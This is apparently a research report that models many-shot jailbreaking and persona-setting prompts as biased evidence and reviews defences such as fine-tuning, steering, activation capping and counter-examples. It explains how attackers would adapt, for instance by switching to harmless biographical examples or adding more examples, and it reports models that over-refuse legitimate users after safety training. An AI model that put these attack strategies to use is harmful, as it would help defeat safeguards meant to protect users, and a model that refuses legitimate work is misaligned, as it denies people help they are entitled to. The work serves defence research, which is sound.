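In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) tested a simple case of strategic sample selection. A computer fills each of two bins with 50 balls of a single colour, and each bin is equally likely to be red or blue. Together, the bins form a project worth one point per red ball. A player called the researcher shows one bin to an evaluator, who has 10, 40 or 70 points and can trade them for the project's value. The researcher earns 100 points if the evaluator makes the trade and nothing if she declines.

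For the first 30 rounds, the researcher picks a bin blindly. The project is worth 75 points on average if the bin is red and 25 if it is blue. For the next 30 rounds, he privately learns the colour of one bin before he picks. His best strategy is to show that bin if it is red and the other bin if it is not. After a red bin, the project is now worth only 67 points on average, because he may have avoided a blue one. A blue bin now means that both are blue. A sophisticated evaluator with 70 points would stop accepting after red, and one with 10 points would stop accepting after blue, while naive evaluators would keep accepting in both cases.

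Researchers followed the best strategy 84 per cent of the time, but evaluators adjusted much less than the theory predicts. Among evaluators with 70 points, acceptance after red fell from 51 to 46 per cent, whereas the theory predicts a fall from 100 to zero. Among those with 10 points, acceptance after blue fell from 60 to 43 per cent. Neither fall was statistically significant. When a computer that always used the best strategy replaced the researcher, both falls were larger and statistically significant (from 65 to 46 per cent and from 88 to 37 per cent). Degan and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about what a human researcher would do explains part of the difference. A language model faces the same uncertainty about attackers.

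The theory predicts that private information should hurt the researcher when the evaluator has 10 or 70 points, because her suspicion costs him more than the extra red bins bring in. In the experiment it never did:

| Evaluator's points | Researcher's predicted payoff, blind → informed | Researcher's payoff in the experiment, blind → informed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 → 75 | 75.9 → 75.5 |
| 40 | 50 → 75 | 59.0 → 64.5 |
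| 70 | 50 → 0 | 29.2 → 33.7 |

Degan and colleagues conclude that the researcher always benefits from being informed, although at 10 points his payoff hardly changed. He avoided the predicted losses mainly because evaluators discounted the selected evidence too little. They also accepted less often than predicted when he chose blindly, so he had less to lose. Evaluators who could get 70 points for rejecting averaged 68.4 when the researcher was informed, so they would have done better never to accept.

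People are also less suspicious of withheld information than the theory of unravelling assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders in a simple disclosure game revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing, unless the receivers had repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and those who withheld more tended to expect a milder response.

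### Evidence that never comes to mind

People may fail to discount selected evidence because the calculation is too hard, or because they never think about the missing evidence. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

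In one round, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70 and the best estimate of the average of all six numbers was 110. The visible numbers averaged 130, and participants gave a mean estimate of 119. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, which the first group could have worked out for themselves, and gave a mean estimate of 110.

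The mean of 119 is misleading because few people consistently discounted by half. Of the participants whose answers followed a stable rule, 87 per cent either made the full correction or ignored the missing numbers entirely. An on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people could make the correction once it occurred to them. More complicated numbers increased neglect even when the missing ones were just as easy to work out. Feedback on six earlier problems did not help, unlike the repeated feedback in the experiment by Jin and colleagues.

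An attacker's success rate depends on whether receivers split into two types or all discount halfway. In the earlier illustration with a rare prompt, a naive model's posterior was 95 per cent, and a sophisticated model's was about 15 per cent when attackers copied the mix of prompts that legitimate users send. A model halfway between them would have a posterior of 55 per cent and would comply every time at a 50 per cent threshold. If half of a large set of models were naive and half sophisticated, attackers would succeed half the time. (This calculation is original.) An experiment on language models should therefore report how individual models respond, as well as the average.

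People respond to a source's interests when someone points them out. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how well language models guard against bad advice, cites evidence that people find research less credible when they learn it was privately funded. But it is easier to notice that a source has a motive than to work out what evidence it left out.

### Models that someone asks about a source

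Language models also discount interested sources, at least in simple cases. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, first used a game in which two players estimate how many more blue than yellow circles an image contains. The second player has the harder image, and either receives advice from the first player or secretly sees the first player's answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards the secretly observed answer than towards advice. They also moved further when the players' rewards were cooperative than when they were competitive. However, the first player's advice could differ from its answer, so the two conditions did not always provide the same information.

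Asking the models to reason step by step made them move further towards the other player's number, whether or not it was advice. In three of four cases they moved more than 60 per cent of the way, compared with about 35 per cent for people.

In the second experiment, advisers recommended a financial product, a property or a medical treatment. The advisers ranged from strangers to people close to the listener, and the payment they received for the recommendation also varied. Wu and colleagues compared the models' ratings of each option with those of a Bayesian listener who assumes that the speaker cares about

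λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

where λ is the speaker's benevolence. The Bayesian listener works out what such a speaker would recommend in each case, then reasons backwards from the recommendation. This is a sophisticated receiver in the sense used here, except that its speaker gives advice and does not select evidence.

The correlation with the Bayesian listener was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among the reasoning models, it was about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it was the listener, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice. A high correlation shows that a model trusted the right advisers more, but not that its discounts were large enough. Each model rated all 16 combinations of adviser and payment in one conversation, which made the differences easy to notice.

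The third experiment used 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Correlations with the Bayesian listener fell below 0.2 for all three models tested, perhaps partly because every message was a paid promotion, so the incentives varied less than in the invented cases. But the models also did worse on longer messages, which suggests that other details distracted them. Adding a sentence telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in every set-up, to as much as 0.31. The added sentence resembles Enke's reminder, but the models remained far from the Bayesian listener.

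Newer work suggests that general warnings do not lead models to discount evidence by the right amount. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models had to decide how much to trust reporters. When one model was warned that the reports were not always accurate, its trust fell only from 0.83 to 0.77 in the cases where it assessed the reporter. In the other cases, it responded to suspicion by not assessing the reporter at all. A model that reacted this way to suspicious examples would protect itself from attackers but would also refuse legitimate users such as the toxicologist.

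A model can also react to a source for the wrong reason. A tobacco company's admission that its product is harmful is usually more credible because it goes against the company's interest. But *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) finds that models sometimes rate an argument lower when it does not fit its stated source. In their explanations, the models mixed their judgement of the argument itself with doubt that the source had made it, though that doubt could be reasonable.

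### Models as receivers in persuasion games

In the experiments of Cheng and You, one language model tries to move another towards a claim, and the receiver states its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). With DeepSeek-R1 as the sender, the average movement was:

| Receiver | After one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
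| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

The following rough check on these figures uses Bayes plausibility and is original to this report. If a receiver knows the sender's policy, its expected position after the messages must, on average, equal its expected position before them. If it reports the nearest whole number, rounding can make its first answer at most half a point too low and its last at most half a point too high, so the average gain can't exceed one point. All three receivers moved further than that after three rounds, and Mistral-7B did so after one message.

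This suggests that the receivers did not fully allow for a sender who would argue for the claim whether or not it was true. It is not proof, because a model may state more agreement than it believes, or may not report the nearest whole number. The selected debate topics may also have had better arguments in their favour than a well-informed receiver would expect. Cheng and You had 45 people review transcripts in which Llama-3.1-8B was the receiver, and concluded that its beliefs moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. They accept that models are not the perfectly rational receivers that the theory assumes.

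Gains were also generally larger when the receiver began with medium or high confidence in the claim. This only partly matches the prediction that Cheng and You draw from the theory. They expect gains to be largest at medium confidence, because a receiver who already agrees has little room to move.

*Information Design With Large Language Models* treats framing as setting the receiver's prior, which the receiver then updates on later messages by Bayes' rule. The sender chooses the framing before learning the state, so a fully Bayesian receiver who knew this would learn nothing from it. An attacker's examples are similarly uninformative if the attacker sends the same ones in every state. Persona-setting examples might therefore fit this model better as framing than as a signal.

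In the accompanying experiment, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 read a clothing company's slogan and product description, then estimated what a certain kind of customer would believe about the clothes. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to those of 55 people, and Claude's put the possibilities in the same order. The experiment does not show whether framing changes a model's own prior, because a model could predict accurately that a slogan would mislead a customer without being misled itself.

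### Examples that set the model's own persona

In the tests of motives, the prompt describes a source and asks the model to judge what the source said. An attacker's prompt need not mention any source. Its examples may look like the model's own earlier replies, and the attacker is trying to influence how the model behaves next. When asked, a model might explain that hand-picked replies reveal little about a company's style, yet still copy the style of those replies.

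A limited search in December 2026 found no experiment on whether models discount persona-setting examples because someone selected them. The closest results come from Liu and colleagues, who presented the same bad advice either as the model's own replies or as the output of a tool. This changed the apparent author of the examples, but not how they were chosen. Models sometimes detect that a prompt is designed to elicit role-play, but this doesn't show that they give its examples less weight.

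Discounting selected examples is also not always right. If a user picks five chatty replies to show what she wants, her choice makes them better evidence of her wishes than five random replies would be. A fair test therefore needs a question whose answer is not up to the person who chose the examples.

### An experiment that would separate the two kinds of receiver

The following design is original and uses only harmless writing styles. A developer tells a model to answer customers in a company's usual style, which the model must infer from past replies. The developer also says that 2 per cent of companies are chatty, that chatty companies send chatty replies 60 per cent of the time, and that other companies do so 15 per cent of the time. The model then sees some past replies, all chatty, and answers a new customer.

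Two versions of the prompt contain exactly the same replies. In one, the developer says that a computer drew each reply at random. In the other, the developer says that an employee who wants the model to be chatty looked through ten random replies for each example and picked a chatty one if there was any. As with the type A replies earlier, the likelihood ratio is 4 for a random chatty reply but only about 1.25 for one picked from ten. The number of examples needed to raise the probability of a chatty company above one half would be:

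| Receiver | Random replies | Each reply picked from ten |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3 | 3 |
| Halfway between the two in log odds | 3 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | 3 | 18 |

A model that discounted the examples half as much as it should would therefore get little protection. If the employee picked each reply from 100 instead of ten, the examples would carry almost no weight with a sophisticated receiver, but three would still be enough to persuade a naive one.

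A model might become cautious merely because the prompt mentions an employee with a stake in the outcome. A third version would test for this by describing an employee who wanted formal replies and picked a formal one whenever any of the replies was formal. A chatty example would then mean that all ten replies were chatty, which is about a million times as likely at a chatty company as at any other. One such example should therefore convince a sophisticated receiver, whereas a model that had only become wary would need more than three.

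The researchers should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, how likely the company is to be chatty. If the model's estimate changes with the method of selection but its own style does not, it can discount a biased source but does not discount the examples that shape its conduct. Another version could follow Enke's control group by telling the model how often an ordinary company would supply each selected reply. If the model discounts the replies only when given these frequencies, it can make the correction but does not make it on its own.

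The developer, not the user, should explain how the examples were chosen, because an attacker could simply say that they were random. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out that anyone can vouch for a source without giving anything up, so a listener learns little from such assurances if the speaker's goals may differ from the listener's.

A model that passed this test might still fail to suspect selection on its own, because real attacks don't come with an honest account of how someone chose the examples. A harder test would leave out the explanation and vary how uniform the examples are. A chatty company would produce ten chatty replies in a row only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so a sophisticated receiver that knew selection was possible would begin to suspect it as the run grew longer, while a naive one would only become more confident that the company was chatty.

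## Defences that change the model

If a model takes selected examples at face value, its developer can try to train it not to. Training could change two terms in the log-odds sum, the prior and the weights of the examples. It might also remove the unwanted persona, which amounts to a prior of exactly zero.

### How each change affects the attacker's choice

The prior is a constant in the sum. Lowering it increases the evidence an attacker needs but doesn't alter how much any example supplies, so the best examples stay the same and the attacker sends more of them. In the running example, cutting the prior from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the crossover point from 8 examples to 14 if evidence adds linearly. If evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples, the crossover rises from 61 to 191. (The calculations in this subsection are original.)

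Honest users need more examples too. If a toxicologist's prompt contains eight examples of the frank answers she wants, the same cut lowers the model's posterior from 53 per cent to 5. An attacker will probably keep adding examples until the model complies, but the toxicologist may conclude that it can't help her.

Training can also reduce the weight of each example by teaching the model to expect such text even when the normal assistant should reply. Halving every weight raises the crossover from 8 to 16 in the linear case and from 61 to 243 in the square-root case. To get the same effect by changing only the prior, training would have to cut it to about 0.04 per cent.

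Training changes the ranking of examples only if it weakens some more than others. Suppose openly harmful examples have a weight of 1 and harmless biographical ones a weight of 0.5, and training cuts the weight of the harmful examples to 0.2 but leaves the harmless ones at 0.5. A developer who tests only harmful examples will find that the attack now takes 20 of them instead of 4, but an attacker who switches to harmless ones needs only 8.

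If training removes the persona, no examples can bring it back, and the attacker has to target the most similar persona that remains. If that persona behaves in much the same way and has a prior of 0.2 per cent, the linear crossover is 13 examples. Removing the first persona is then no more effective than cutting its prior tenfold would have been.

| Effect of training | Crossover, linear evidence | Crossover, square-root evidence | Attacker's best response |
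|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 61 | |
| Prior falls from 2% to 0.1% | 14 | 191 | More examples of the same kind |
| Every weight halves | 16 | 243 | More examples of the same kind |
| Some weights fall more than others | Depends on the examples | Depends on the examples | Possibly a different kind of example |
| Persona disappears | None | None | A different persona |

### Which effect ordinary post-training has

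Arora and colleagues tested this on their small models, which had been trained on equal amounts of text from five artificial sources. They trained the models further on text from one favoured source, then fitted their Bayesian law to the new learning curves. The fitted prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source once the amount of fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. Smaller amounts strongly changed the prior but not what the models had learned about each source. With enough fine-tuning, the models also became worse at predicting text from the other four sources, which is the closest any of these experiments came to removing a persona. But the heaviest fine-tuning used as much text as five passes through the original training data.

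The experiments also included direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make one text in each pair more probable relative to the other. This training affected the models' knowledge of all five sources and even made text from the favoured source less probable. All four formulas fitted the curves worse as training continued, which makes it harder to separate the method's effect on the prior from its effect on the evidence.

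Arora and colleagues also compared a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned version had a lower fitted prior for the three dark personality questionnaires and for harmful requests, but the posterior for each of these behaviours still approached its maximum as examples accumulated. They conclude that instruction tuning changes the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them, and suggest that tuning may use too little computation, compared with the original training, to change that knowledge.

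This compares one pair of models, and the law fitted the questionnaires much better than the harmful requests. A fitted prior also doesn't show whether a model assigns a persona a low probability or suppresses the replies that persona would give. If training subtracts a constant from the log odds of every harmful reply, the learning curve is the same as it would be with a lower prior.

Estimates in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* suggest that a low prior may achieve little. Its experiments with Llama models suggest that the natural logarithm log(1/α), where α is the prior, might be between 18 and 30, which means a prior between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They also suggest that each sentence of bad text adds between 5 and 20 to the log odds. Even with the lowest prior and the weakest evidence in those ranges, six sentences are enough to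 reach even odds. These estimates depend on a model fine-tuned to stand in for the bad component, and its text may have been unusually easy to recognise.

Post-training can make some kinds of evidence less effective, as *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) shows for factual claims. The study measured how often models followed false statements in their prompts instead of what they had learned in training. Instruction-tuned models followed a terse false statement much less often than the same models before tuning. When the false claim came in a coherent passage that presented evidence for it, the difference almost disappeared, and both versions followed it in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. Tuning therefore changed which evidence was most effective. Nobody has shown that tuning has the same effect on examples of a persona.

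Early attempts to train models against many-shot jailbreaking had much the same effect as lowering the prior. Anthropic reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a model to refuse such prompts "merely delayed the jailbreak", because the attack still worked with more examples. Fine-tuning had raised the surprisal of a harmful reply without changing the power-law exponent, which determines how quickly surprisal falls as examples accumulate. With an exponent of 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many examples to offset a doubling of surprisal at every prompt length, which is little protection when a prompt can hold thousands.

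### Training that flattens the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, obtained a better result by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were attacks in which a supposed assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user between 8 and 65 times, followed by a proper reply to the last question. The rest were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, which they included to preserve the model's other abilities. In half the attacks, invented labels replaced the standard markers that show who is speaking. Ackerman and Panickssery believe this variety is why their training generalised where the earlier attempts had failed.

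They then tested the model on 100 new prompts from each of four sets, two of which had played no part in the training. Each prompt held 48 examples, or 28 in the third set. Two other language models judged whether the replies were appropriate:

| Examples in the prompt | Inappropriate replies before training | Inappropriate replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, set used in training | 44–46% | 2% |
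| Harmful answers, second set | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful answers, third set | 21–22% | 4% |
| Insults, set used in training | 96–97% | 0–3% |

(Ranges show where the two judges differed.) After training, the rates were about the same as the 0 to 4 per cent for prompts with no examples.

On three of the four sets, the curve flattened or reversed slightly, so further harmful examples no longer made a harmful reply more likely and sometimes made it less likely. On the fourth, the set of harmful answers used in training, further examples still made a harmful reply more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would begin to work again on this set at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. This is four times their model's context window, but Anthropic had noted a year earlier that some models already had context windows of a million tokens.

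A developer might not need to train on prompts that long. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) presents theoretical and experimental evidence that training on short attacks also protects against longer ones, but it studies adversarial prompts in general, not personas built up from examples.

The training did little damage to ordinary in-context learning in the one task that tested it directly. The model had to label the digits of a string of ones and zeros as odd or even, with no instructions and up to 64 examples, and did as well as before. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, and its score for general conversation fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10.

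Long harmless conversations were the exception. The judges found the trained model's replies acceptable, but in pairwise comparisons they preferred the original model's replies 52 to 59 per cent of the time and the trained model's 18 to 23 per cent. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that more varied harmless conversations in the training data would fix this. The results on odd and even digits also give little evidence of whether the model can still pick up a harmless persona, such as the chatty style a company wants, from examples. A defence that flattened every persona's curve would remove that ability too.

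The curves may be flat because the model now gives harmful examples less weight as evidence of its own character, or because it has learned to recognise a long run of harmful replies as an attack. Either change might leave the harmless facts about Hitler as effective as before, because no reply in such a prompt is harmful. The experiments did not include such prompts. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) instead interprets the attack as a drift in the model's internal representations that resembles fine-tuning. If that is right, the division into prior and evidence may not describe what training changes.

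In one variant of the training, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict the supposed assistant's harmful replies inside the user's message, hoping that it would learn to distinguish them from its own. If the model expects attackers to write such replies, reading them gives it little evidence about its own character. This variant flattened the curves very well, and the model's other abilities seemed intact. But Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned it as too dangerous, because the model might also have been learning to behave badly.

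### Activation steering as a change of prior

A developer can also use activation steering, which acts while the model is running and leaves its weights unchanged. To find the direction to add to the model's internal activity, Bigelow and colleagues run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract the average activity for one from the average for the other. They argue that if the model represents a persona along such a direction, adding m units of it shifts the log odds by a constant amount:

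log odds after N examples = a × m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here a is the effect of one unit of steering, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. The new term doesn't depend on the examples, so steering is equivalent to changing the prior. A developer who steers away from an unwanted persona makes m negative. For instance, a shift of −3 in log odds is almost exactly equivalent to lowering the prior from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so it would move the crossover from 8 to 14 or from 61 to 191. The attacker's best examples would again stay the same.

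In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a persona-matching answer followed the predicted S-shaped curve for steering strengths between −3 and 3 on the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism questionnaires, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two questionnaires about nihilism. Within these ranges, log odds rose roughly in proportion to steering strength, so the probability changed fastest between about −1 and 1 and levelled off beyond that. After many examples, the model matched the persona nearly all the time at every strength in the range, so moderate steering could not counteract the effect of a long prompt.

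Stronger steering doesn't help either. Outside these ranges, the model's answers moved towards chance, even after very long prompts. On a yes-or-no questionnaire, a model answering at chance matches the unwanted persona half the time, far more often than an unsteered model does before it sees any examples. Steering also worked in only one or a few of the model's layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent beliefs in a more complex way, or that the steering method failed to find the right direction.

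Ackerman and Panickssery also tried steering, but to change the weight of the examples rather than the prior. Their directions represented who had written a piece of text, the user or the model itself. Every version was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt ordinary in-context learning as well. Fine-tuning the model to use these directions did not reliably beat fine-tuning alone. In one attempt, they first taught the model to tell from the directions which words the assistant had written. It learned this perfectly, but this didn't help it refuse many-shot attacks.

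### A floor instead of a shift

*The Assistant Axis* proposes activation capping, which intervenes only when the model strays. It measures how far the model's internal activity lies along the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. If h is that activity, v the direction and τ the lowest permitted value, capping replaces h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along v. A position above τ stays as it is, and a lower one rises to τ.

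In principle, this could limit the attacker in a way that a constant shift cannot. Suppose the log odds of the unwanted persona depended only on the model's position along this direction. A floor on the position would then be a ceiling on the log odds, and if the ceiling lay below zero, no number of examples could reach the crossover point. (This argument is original.)

In experiments with Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. The attacks were instructions to adopt a harmful persona, not sets of examples. Without capping, they succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the study's three models, so after a reduction of that size more than a quarter would still succeed.

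The remaining failures are unsurprising, because distance from the Assistant is an imperfect guide to harm. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gives more harmful replies as the demon. The four tests covered instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, so they don't show whether a capped model can still adopt a harmless character at a user's request. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages.

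### Could training produce a sophisticated receiver?

A sophisticated receiver would also have a curve that levels off. In the invented population of 1,000 users, suppose that all 100 attackers imitate the 18 legitimate users perfectly, however many examples those users send. More examples help the model rule out the other 882 honest users, but they can't help it distinguish legitimate users from attackers. If each example has a weight of 0.5, the posterior after n examples is

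18 / (18 + 100 + 882 × e^(−0.5n))

This gives the following probabilities of a legitimate need, compared with those of the naive model:

| Number of examples | Naive model | Sophisticated model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 13% | 8% |
| 8 | 53% | 13% |
| 16 | 98% | 15% |

The sophisticated model still learns from examples. It stops at 15 per cent because the total weight of evidence for a legitimate need can't exceed the logarithm of 982/100, or about 2.3. (This calculation is original too.)

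A flat curve does not prove that training has produced such a receiver, because a model that ignored its examples would also have one. The two differ in how they treat honest users whose prompts resemble an attack, and the evidence on this is discouraging. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two small Llama models on the jailbreak prompts that most often produced harmful replies. These were not many-shot prompts. The attacks' success rate fell from 11.5 per cent for one model and 20.1 per cent for the other to between 1 and 3 per cent. But the models' refusal rate for harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22 per cent to 74–94 per cent.

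Adding an equal number of such harmless requests to the training data reduced refusals to 30–51 per cent in the larger model and 52–72 per cent in the smaller one, but raised the attacks' success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points. Both models had therefore become somewhat better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, though they still refused far more harmless requests than before any of this training.

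*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports a similar problem with cues that point a model towards a particular answer to a multiple-choice question. Training made models follow such cues less, but did not teach them which ones to follow. The effect extended to wordings the models had never seen in training, but weakened when the cue came after the answer options instead of before them. The models seem to have learned more about where to expect a misleading cue than about how to judge one.

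A developer could also train the model to discount examples that were chosen selectively, though this is untested. The training would need cases in which the right discount is known. The company-style test described earlier could supply them, because the developer chooses how each set of replies is selected and can calculate the correct posterior. The developer could then reward the model for stating that posterior accurately and for replying in a style that fits it. The training should leave out some selection methods, so that the developer can test whether the model has learned to reason about selection or only memorised a correction for each method.

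Even a model that learned this perfectly would need an estimate of how common attackers are. A model that learned its discount when 100 of the 1,000 users were attackers would keep refusing the toxicologist after the number fell to 10, and one that learned it at 10 would keep complying after the number rose to 100. Since attackers adapt faster than a developer can retrain a model, it may be better to train only the reasoning and supply the current share of attackers from outside the model.

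## Defences that change the prompt

A developer can also defend a model without changing its weights, by adding text to a prompt, shortening it, labelling its parts, or screening it before the model reads it. Some of these measures restrict what an attacker can send. Others give the model information that the attacker doesn't control, such as the current share of attackers.

### Counter-examples

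A developer can add examples in which the assistant behaves properly. If the attacker supplies n examples with a weight of w each, and the developer supplies d examples with a weight of v each in the opposite direction, then

log odds = log prior odds + n × w − d × v

and the crossover point is at

n* = (d × v − log prior odds) / w

In the running example, the log prior odds are −3.89 and w is 0.5. Eight defending examples, each with a v of 0.5, subtract 4 from the log odds, so the crossover rises from 8 attacking examples to 16. Eight more defending examples would raise it to 24, but the attacker could respond by sending 24.

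Only the length of the prompt ends this race. In a prompt with room for 10,000 examples, the developer would need 4,997 defending examples to keep the posterior below one half however the attacker used the rest. Honest users would lose half of the space. (The calculations in this subsection are original.)

Counter-examples don't change which of the attacker's examples have the most weight, so the attacker's best response is to send more of the same kind. Eight counter-examples would raise the crossover from 61 to 82, assuming square-root evidence and Bigelow and colleagues' extension of their equation to mixed prompts.

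The developer's one advantage is that it can put its examples last. If the forgetting that Gupta and colleagues measured with coin flips also applied to personas, which is untested, each new example would multiply the weight of all earlier ones by 0.88. After eight defending examples, the attacker's examples would then have a total weight of at most 1.5, however many there were, against 2.7 for the developer's, so the attack would always fail.

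### Adding counter-examples only to risky prompts

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, apply the same sum of log odds to models that read both images and text, with a safe mode and a harmful mode as the two hypotheses. They add benign examples rather than limit the number of examples, because a limit would also restrict what users can teach the model.

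The first defence tried was to add eight benign examples to every prompt. This lowered average scores on standard tests, which contained no attacks, from 79.1 to 76.8 for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and from 59.2 to 56.1 for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B.

Their main defence uses a small separate classifier to score each prompt's risk. Low-risk prompts go to the model unchanged, and the system may refuse high-risk ones. For prompts in between, it inserts benign examples after the user's text, just before the final question. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B against attacks that combined eight harmful examples with altered images. Each defence that added examples used five.

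| Defence | Successful attacks | Average score on harmless tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 72.1 |
| Examples of refusals in every prompt | 43.0% | 71.6 |
| Benign examples in every prompt | 38.1% | 70.3 |
| Benign examples or refusal, depending on risk | 25.6% | 71.5 |

Without harmful examples in the prompt, the attacks succeeded 26.3 per cent of the time, so the risk-based defence roughly cancelled the increase in success that the harmful examples had caused.

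The classifier sent about three quarters of these attacks to the middle group and a quarter to refusal. With refusals alone, 46.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, and with selective insertion alone, 34.9 per cent did. Oddly, inserting examples into all prompts was less effective than inserting them into only some, with 38.1 per cent of attacks succeeding. The two versions may have used different benign examples, in which case selecting the risky prompts does not explain the whole gain.

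These figures also allow a rough estimate of the weights, original to this report, if the success rate is treated as the probability of the harmful mode. Eight harmful examples added 1.34 to the log odds, or 0.17 each. Five benign examples in every prompt subtracted 0.79, or 0.16 each, so it is reasonable here to assume that harmful and benign examples have equal weights. In another of the experiments, benign examples had less effect. The success rate was 49.2 per cent with four harmful examples alone and 40.8 per cent with four harmful and four benign, a reduction in log odds of only about 0.08 per benign example. The position of the benign examples may explain part of the difference, because the defence places them last.

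### Contrary facts against a fine-tuned persona

Berczi and colleagues used counter-examples against a persona created by fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on their 90 facts about Hitler, then filled its prompt with ordinary assistant answers, such as one saying that an AI has no physical form and so doesn't wear glasses.

After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71 per cent of the time, and the contrary facts restored 68 per cent of the alignment it had lost. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99 per cent of the time, and the contrary facts restored only 14 per cent. This fits the idea that fine-tuning raises the prior. In log odds, 71 per cent is 0.9 and 99 per cent is 4.6, so the same contrary evidence must move the model much further after five passes.

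In the models trained for one or two passes, the rate of identifying as Hitler rose with the first four and eight contrary facts before it fell. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and brought out the persona before the content of the answers could outweigh it.

They also trained a model to adopt the persona only when a question carried a certain tag. Contrary facts with the tag lowered its rate of identifying as Hitler on tagged questions from 60 per cent to zero. Contrary facts without the tag raised it to 72 per cent. If each rate comes from 100 answers, as in their main experiment, chance could explain part of that rise. But the untagged facts didn't suppress the persona, perhaps because they taught the model that ordinary answers go with untagged questions. A developer who doesn't know what triggers a persona therefore can't assume that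 counter-examples will suppress it.

### When both sides choose the evidence

Economists' results on receivers who get information from senders with opposite aims seem encouraging for a developer who adds evidence. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) give the example of an oil lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist who commission independent reports for the same politician, where whatever one lobbyist gains, the other loses. They prove that in most such games, every equilibrium fully reveals the state.

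Either lobbyist could commission a report that reveals everything, so neither will accept less than they would get from full revelation. Neither can get more, because the other would then get less. The politician won't be left in doubt, because at least one lobbyist could then gain from a report that almost settled the question. A version of this result holds even if each lobbyist can only reveal everything or repeat one standard test as many times as they choose.

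Competing examples would not necessarily reveal which users have a legitimate need. The politician learns from a report because its findings depend on the truth, but a fixed set of eight defending examples is the same for the toxicologist and for an attacker. A sophisticated model that knew the developer added them to every prompt would ignore them, so they protect a model only to the extent that it is naive. If the developer adds them only to risky prompts, a sophisticated model could learn from their presence that the classifier had flagged the prompt.

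Competition can also reduce the information a receiver gets. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that it can increase or reduce this information, depending on which signals each sender can use. Ravindran and Cui construct a case in which either sender alone would move the receiver's belief from 50 per cent to about 25 or 75 per cent. When both are present, each chooses a signal that moves the belief by only about one percentage point, because this stops the other from reaching the beliefs it prefers. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), two senders together revealed more than one did, and receivers earned more, but the senders did not reveal everything, as the theory predicts they would.

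A developer would contribute more as a second sender by supplying evidence that differs between users, such as a check of professional credentials.

### Limits on length and variety

Anthropic says that shortening the context window is the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but it prefers a solution that keeps the benefits of long inputs. In the running example, a limit of seven examples would keep the posterior at 40 per cent or less. The attacker's best response is to look for stronger examples. Seven examples with a weight of 0.56 each would be enough, as would three of the type A replies described earlier.

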